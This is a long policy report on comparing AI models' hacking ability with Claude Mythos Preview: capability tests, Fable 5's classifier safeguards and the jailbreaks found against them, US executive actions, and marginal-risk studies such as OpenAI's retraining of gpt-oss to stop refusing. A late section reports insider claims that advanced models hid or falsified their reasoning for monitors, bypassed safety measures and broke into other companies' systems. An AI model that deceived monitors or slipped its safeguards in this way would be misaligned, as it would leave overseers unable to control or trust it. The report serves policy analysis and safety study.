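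The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models identified the full chain of errors, one identified part of it, and another classified the code as secure. Rankings also changed from task to task. On a simple exercise with code that looks dangerous but isn't, some small models gave the right answer while many larger and more expensive ones got it wrong.

Fort's test removed the need to search for the flaws, which is much of the difficulty in real code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to finding a needle among a couple of straws instead of in a haystack. The prompts also asked about security problems. The published results for the two flaws include no score for Mythos Preview on the same questions.

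A follow-up test showed why the search matters. Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. The models correctly judged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model that catches all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,670 reports, which someone would have to sort through to find the 10 real flaws. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, since the repaired function closely resembles a flawed one.

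Fort answers that a well-designed system can do the searching and sorting, so the model at its center matters less. AISLE's record supports this better than the test does. Since mid-2025, AISLE had used models from several developers to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 in a single OpenSSL security release. Its later *System Over Model* describes a scanner that AISLE tried on both known flaws and patched code. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. AISLE sells this kind of work, and the count does not show how serious the flaws were or how much effort it took to find them. But AISLE made real discoveries in full programs, which is good evidence that finding flaws did not require Mythos Preview.

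AISLE has much less evidence about exploits. The FreeBSD flaw left room for about 304 bytes of attack code, but the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview split the code across 15 network requests. When Fort described the problem to the smaller models, none produced this solution. Several produced other approaches that looked plausible, but he hadn't tried them. He also cautioned that his experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit this flaw on their own.

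A threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview is easier to defend for exploit development than for finding flaws, because in April no other publicly tested model came close to it at building exploits. A release rule that measured only whether a model could recognize the FreeBSD flaw in supplied code would restrict a tiny open model along with Mythos Preview. It would also restrict many other models that cannot carry out an attack, and developers could not recall the open ones already released.

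### GPT-5.5 and trusted access

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 more widely than Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. Sceptics about Mythos Preview noted that the two models scored similarly on many hacking tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But Epoch AI pointed out that some of Mythos Preview's scores came from a weaker early checkpoint, and that several of the tests were too easy to separate the models. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had generally released the version it gave Glasswing partners.

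OpenAI varied its protections by user. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted researchers models with fewer guardrails, according to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to the public with protections. He suggested that Anthropic could refuse more hacking requests than necessary at first, or pass risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding tool, Codex. He thought that keeping models for internal use was risky and that developers learn much more about a model after they release it.

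The two companies mainly disagreed about whether safeguards were already good enough. Anthropic had announced in April that it eventually wanted to offer "Mythos-class models at scale", and that it would first try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

### One model in two forms

Two months later Anthropic did much of what Barak had suggested. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. It also upgraded Glasswing partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards.

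When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that fewer than 5 percent of sessions would switch to Opus. It admitted that it had made the classifiers overcautious and that they would catch some harmless requests. It also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

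Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously offered to the public, and did not argue that it was less capable than Mythos Preview. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing it because of "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Those safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable to release in June, although a comparable level of ability had been enough to rule out general release of Mythos Preview in April.

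This made the evidence about safeguards decisive, though it was thinner than the evidence about capability. Outsiders paid by Anthropic had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. If such discoveries come at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about one per 333 hours. The result was therefore compatible with ten people, working a combined 400 hours a week, finding one within days. AISI had also made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

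Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage. That aim is reasonable, but Anthropic did not quantify it, so another developer could not use it as a standard for its own safeguards.

A jailbreak prompted the US government to issue the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. When they returned at the start of July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in "over 99%" of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through unless Anthropic notices the failed attempts and closes the account. The figure also covers only one technique, and attackers will look for others.

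### From version 5.1 to version 5.2

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement through a fixed threshold. When it slowed its Astra model in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Axios reported that Anthropic said the same week that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

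By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach Critical, the top level of its scale. It still planned to release the model broadly, but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic updated its pair of models that week. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, reported that Fable 5.1 was cheaper and had new security and privacy safeguards. Axios described the update as a response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Complaints about refusals are predictable when a developer relies on classifiers, because making a classifier strict enough to stop more attacks also makes it interfere more with legitimate security work.

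Developers can ease that tradeoff by finding out more about the user. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Security teams could apply for the level that suited their work, and Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. The program covered Mythos 5.1 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which approved teams could use with classifiers that blocked less. Anthropic had started by picking partners to use one exceptional model, and it now had a standing application process for most of its leading models.

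The current versions came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos available by application for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay for Mythos Preview after their free credits ran out.

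A rule restricting every model as capable as Mythos Preview would have kept both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 from general release. In practice, both companies have treated dangerous hacking ability as a reason to require strong safeguards and to vet users who get fewer of them. Comparison with the reference model helps identify which models need this treatment, but not how strong the safeguards must be.

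### What the delay achieved

Dario Amodei has put the delay at about four months and presents it as time for defenders to repair their software. The length depends on the starting date. Fable 5 came out two months after the April announcement and three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

Defenders used the time, according to reports Epoch AI collected from several Glasswing partners. Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it had found no new kinds of flaw. These are the partners' own assessments, and they do not show how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited.

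Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Anthropic's disclosure process allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a maintainer and publishing the details. For a flaw reported on April 7, that period ended on August 20, ten weeks after Fable 5's release. Users then have to install the fix. Delaying the release gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic could not have counted on them to finish before June, so it needed the safeguards to limit exploitation of the remaining flaws.

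### The charge of marketing

Some experts did not accept that there was an emergency. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the episode a marketing stunt. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

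Anthropic stood to gain from warning that its model was too powerful to release, because the warning also advertised the model. By June the company was promoting Fable 5 as "Mythos-class", a label that had marked a danger in April. But Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales and committed up to $100 million in free use. Its motives are hard to establish from outside, but a release rule depends on whether the model could do what Anthropic described, not on those motives.

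LeCun's argument is about half right. Small models can do much of the analysis once someone has isolated the flawed code, and AISLE had found many serious flaws without Mythos Preview. But the exploit results contradict him, because the other models researchers tested in the same way were far behind. Independent testing by AISI also supports Anthropic's basic claim, since it found that the model could exploit weakly defended systems.

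In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it was unsure how people might misuse it, but the model turned out to be harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview is different, because OpenAI had a general worry about an unfamiliar technology, while Anthropic had working exploits for software that most of the world uses. Epoch AI came to a similar view after weighing the sceptics' case. It expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, developers would have to patch software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

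### Doubts about the strongest internal models

By November 2026, some of the developers' staff doubted that safeguards would be enough for the next models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, that the companies had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. The sources were anonymous and the article contains no test results, so it is hard to tell how widespread this view is or which models it concerns.

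They described a danger that the models themselves will get around human control. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing for a different reason, which was that outsiders might use the model for attacks. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them.

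The classifiers on Fable 5 and the vetting of Mythos 5 users were mainly designed to prevent misuse. They do little to protect against a model that deceives its own developer, and comparing a model with Mythos Preview on hacking tests would not reveal such deception.

Staff and outside researchers have debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. In one version, customers would get products for fields such as science and mathematics but no direct access to the strongest models. Others question whether the companies should train new models at all. Some insiders believe the control problem can be solved, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

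OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

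## How the US government has used comparisons with Mythos

No published US law, order or regulation names Claude Mythos Preview, or any other model, as the threshold for reviewing or restricting AI models. Officials have informally compared other models with it, and the evidence is mostly reporters' accounts of what officials told developers. Outsiders have to infer the practice from an executive order and three decisions the administration made between June and August 2026.

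Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach to AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after President Trump set out to free the industry from government constraints. It called Mythos the first model to cause panic and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched it. Epoch AI later found Mythos Preview well ahead at building exploits, but officials had reason to expect any policy on Mythos to apply soon to other companies' models.

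### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Axios reported that disagreement inside the administration over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be had delayed the order for weeks. The signed order was milder than an earlier draft. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that it asks developers to submit models 30 days ahead, down from 90 in the draft.

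The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials, but does not need their agreement.

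The order therefore covers only hacking and leaves the measure and the threshold to a classified process. Its wording allows that process to use either a fixed threshold or a comparison with Mythos. A model that was useful only for making biological weapons would not qualify, however dangerous it was.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch, although news reports often describe the review as taking place in the 30 days before release. GPT-5.6 went to partners about two weeks before its public launch. On that schedule,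 a full 30-day review would start about six weeks before the public launch.

The government also wants defenders to have covered models. A separate part of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples of such operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

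The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes the government to require a license, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. This clause applies only to that section, and another provision preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, such as export controls. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines the review. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge the NSA's decision.

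### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, which it said was the only way to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

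Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Officials feared that users could get help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harm. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), reported concerns about Chinese access to Mythos added to the alarm.

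The government did not publish its reasoning, but the connection with Mythos is fairly clear. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so users who got past Fable's safeguards might gain the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The risk depended on how much of that ability Amazon's technique unlocked.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, so the technique provided "no Mythos-specific uplift".

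Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to check that a flaw is real, but it can also give an attacker a starting point.

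Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that they considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7 as alternatives that could do the same work. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved prompts meant for defensive work and did not show mass exploitation.

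Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Stamos said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous chains of attack. He said that Fable 5 could not find every security bug in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), and that Amazon was not claiming it could.

The experts had good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, but this did not rule out a better technique. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and the government could reasonably have worried that one would give attackers access to a stronger model than GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic, though, officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling a product over such a finding would stop almost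 all releases of new frontier models if the same standard were applied to every company.

The letter also had critics outside the government. SC Media reported that Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, found parts of the letter contradictory. He also pointed out that most defenders would still not have Mythos if the government lifted the directive, because Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing.

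Ten days after the directive, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it was unclear why OpenAI could release its model while Anthropic remained under export controls. A rule restricting every model that scored at least as high as Mythos 5 on CyberGym would have applied to GPT-5.5-Cyber. But reproducing a known flaw is much easier than carrying out a complete attack, so similar scores do not mean that the two models were equally dangerous.

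The administration may also have treated Anthropic differently for political reasons. They had fought for months over the military's use of AI, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the directive reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". The public evidence is not enough to tell, but a published test that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to check.

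The government restored access in two stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small number of approved organizations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as government organizations, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as American cybersecurity firms. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added protections against the technique Amazon found.

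In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Lutnick mentioned Mythos as part of an agreement with one company and did not make it a threshold for others. Anthropic did not have to make either model less capable, so the decision to restore access depended on safeguards and cooperation.

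### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In late June, before GPT-5.6 was released, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners while the administration built its system for testing new models. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the directive against Anthropic, and the government had been able to preview what GPT-5.6 could do.

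Axios's source attributed the request to "Mythos-like" capability and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." The source said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for such models. This is the clearest account of a reference-based threshold in US policy. In this account, if a model is about as capable as Mythos, its developer limits the release while officials check the safeguards. But the account comes from one anonymous person, who did not say which tests officials had used or how close to Mythos a model had to be.

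OpenAI had published a result that supported the comparison. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's engine, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent and Mythos Preview 74.2 percent. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, so each is worth about 2.4 points, more than three times the gap between the models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that Sol produced about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview. If both models had cost the same per output token, an attacker could have made about three attempts with Sol for the price of one with Mythos.

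Sol did not complete a working exploit on its own in OpenAI's other tests, which suggested that it was less dangerous. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical and, according to Axios, said it was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could build complete exploits, so whether Sol was "Mythos-like" depended on which results officials considered most important.

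Later evidence favored the government's view. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Sol did better than Mythos 5. If officials had relied only on OpenAI's rating, they might have underestimated Sol. They may have seen similar results in their own tests before making the request, but they have not published any.

The government's role in approving the release was unclear. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. When the limits ended in July, a White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light" because OpenAI did not need one. Legally, the official was right, since the executive order did not require clearance. But the request came about two weeks after the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so refusing it would have been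 a serious risk even though it was voluntary. OpenAI limited a major product and widened access only after the government lifted its restrictions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", but the company complied, and the delay was short. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly in the same week that Elon Musk announced the public release of a rival model, Grok 4.5. Booz Allen's index later put Grok 4.5 slightly ahead of Sol on hacking. If the government had used that index and set its threshold at Sol's level, it would have had to treat Grok 4.5 the same way.

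### The August framework

The administration presented its framework to AI companies at the White House on August 4. People who described the meetings to Axios said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a slightly narrower account. Its article *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026) reported that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art security and attack abilities on benchmarks. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, it added that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art, though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify.

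"State-of-the-art" usually means comparable to the best models available at the time. If the framework uses the term this way, its baseline rises as models improve, as it does in the British definition of frontier AI. Suppose the best model completes 80 of 100 hacking tasks and the framework covers any model within 10 tasks of it, so the threshold is 70. If a new model then completes 95, the threshold rises to 85, and the framework no longer covers a model that completes 80, even though that model is as capable as the one that originally caused concern.

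The second part of the definition would not solve this problem because, as reported, a model has to be state of the art and also pose a national security risk. A dangerous model that is no longer among the best would fall outside the framework. Officials could still review it if meeting either condition were enough. They might also interpret "state-of-the-art" loosely enough to include older models, but a developer that had not seen the framework could not know this.

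During the 30-day review, the framework also limits employees' access to the model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, but under the executive order, the NSA's director still decides which models qualify for it.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will receive, especially if its safeguards are in place. But a review that starts weeks before release would come too late to prevent incidents during training. Xinhua noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems at that stage.

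### Whether to include open models

The August version of the framework left out open-weight models. According to Axios, it stated that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Developers cannot recall an open model, so review before release is more important for open models than for closed ones.

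Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, the Daily Signal reported the next day. On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to do so. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes the plan as covering open models once they reach "frontier-level capabilities".

The effect of a "frontier-level" standard depends on whether it rises as models improve. Open models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If "frontier-level" means as good as the best current model, an open model that stays four months behind will never qualify, even after it passes the level that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. If the level is fixed at Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6, open models will reach it eventually, and their developers can anticipate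 when. A fixed level would be much more useful, because the danger from an open model depends on what people can do with it, not on how it ranks.

The framework would still do little about the strongest open models, because many of them are Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which the administration cannot expect from labs in rival countries. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A lower threshold would not help, and if only American developers submit their open models, the review could delay those models while Chinese ones remain available.

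### The dispute over secret thresholds

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other developers, researchers and US allies to guess. It was unclear, for example, whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that critics called the secrecy "baffling".

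There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them or, if it wanted to avoid a review, to do badly. Some tasks might also reveal software flaws or attack methods that US agencies want to hide from adversaries.

A flexible threshold has advantages too. A hacking benchmark can become too easy for models within weeks, so a score written into a regulation could soon be useless. Naming Mythos as the threshold would require specifying a version, because a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview appeared considerably stronger than the first. Flexibility also lets officials consider a model's safeguards, as they did when they allowed Fable 5 to return.

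But these arguments do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could publish which kinds of attack it tests for, how long a decision takes and how a developer can dispute the result without revealing any tasks. It could also say whether the threshold moves when better models appear. The executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so the administration chose to withhold the rest.

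Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't opt out of the government's label. He called the NSA's test a benchmark that a developer "can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not find out why its model received the label. The label could matter even without a legal penalty, because customers and investors may treat it as an official finding that the model is dangerous.

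Others are concerned about who makes the decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes it, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA has expertise in hacking, but it is used to working in secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes combining a classified test with a final decision by the NSA's director. A civilian agency could make the same judgment from the NSA's results and publish its reasons, leaving out the classified details.

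Most smaller developers did not attend the August meeting, and they complain that they do not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

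The disadvantage is probably small for most of these companies, because their models are too weak to qualify for review. It is greater for a small company whose model is close to the threshold. A large competitor that knows the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review, while the small company may not learn about the review until its model is nearly ready. When leading developers release new models every six weeks or so, an unexpected 30-day delay could take up much of the time in which the small company's model is competitive.

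The Center for American Progress called the program a de facto licensing system. The order's text rules out a license, and there is no public evidence that the government has punished a company for declining a review. The criticism better describes the pressure on developers. Xinhua reported that some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without going through the voluntary process. After June, they knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours.

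Unclear rules could also lead developers to remove abilities that defenders need. Stamos told Axios that the June directive had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Moussouris argued that any fix for the problem Amazon had found would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. A developer that does not know where the threshold is may stay well below it, even if the government would have accepted a more capable model with good safeguards.

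Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still keep the test questions secret. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling on the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the administration had not done so, even as concern about the dangers of AI was growing.

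## Comparing a model with what is already available

When Anthropic objected to the June order against Fable 5, it pointed out that other public models could already find the same software flaws. Developers use similar reasoning to justify releasing models in the first place. It depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The full argument has three premises:

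1. Developers and governments should judge a release by the harm it adds.
2. The people who might misuse the model can already get similar help elsewhere.
3. Releasing the model will not change what other developers release.

If all three are true, the release adds little risk, even if the model could help someone do serious damage. The available alternatives change every few weeks, so a model that looks too risky to release in January may pass the same test in June without having changed.

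### Origins in the debate over open models

The argument became prominent in 2024, when US policymakers were deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

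- Specify the threat model.
- Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
- Analyze the defenses that exist without them.
- Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
- Analyze how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The step on existing defenses is easy to overlook. Suppose an open model lets criminals write twice as many fraudulent emails, but spam filters catch nearly all of them. The added risk depends on how many more emails get past the filters.

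Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that this research was not enough to characterize the marginal risk of open models. They thought the risk was low in some cases, but a lack of evidence does not show that it is low in general. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps of the framework and made different assumptions.

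In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took up the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that an executive order had required. The report covers powerful general-purpose models that could also be used for harm. It defines their marginal risks as those "unique to the deployment" of such models with open weights, compared with existing technologies, including closed models.

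If closed models count as part of what is already available, the comparison depends on how well their safeguards work. An equally capable open model adds little if those safeguards are easy to defeat, but could add a great deal if they are strong. NTIA admitted that little was known technically about how well different safeguards worked, and said that those on closed models might provide significant extra protection.

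NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor open models and not restrict them for the time being. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a summary of the report, the monitoring was to include how long open models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones. The government could then restrict access if the evidence justified it. NTIA therefore treated marginal risk as something to keep measuring, and its 2024 conclusion does not settle whether a model released in 2026 should be restricted.

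### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind in August 2025, when deciding whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticized the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so its original refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

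The researchers therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve an existing model but could not build one as good from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers compared the resulting version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, the level at which it requires strong safeguards. This tested whether gpt-oss stayed within a level of capability that OpenAI had already accepted. In biology, they also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to measure how much it added to what anyone could already download.

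| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Existing open models | Clearly better on one of four in-house tests, and about equal or slightly better on the others | Not compared |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In OpenAI's own tests, it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

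Further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking problems. An attacker searching through code on a private machine might manage that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

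Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI also considered threat models and possible safeguards in making that decision.

The biology comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was. Further training raised gpt-oss's scores, but the researchers did not have the capacity to train the other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Overestimating the relative danger of gpt-oss is the safer error when deciding whether to release it.

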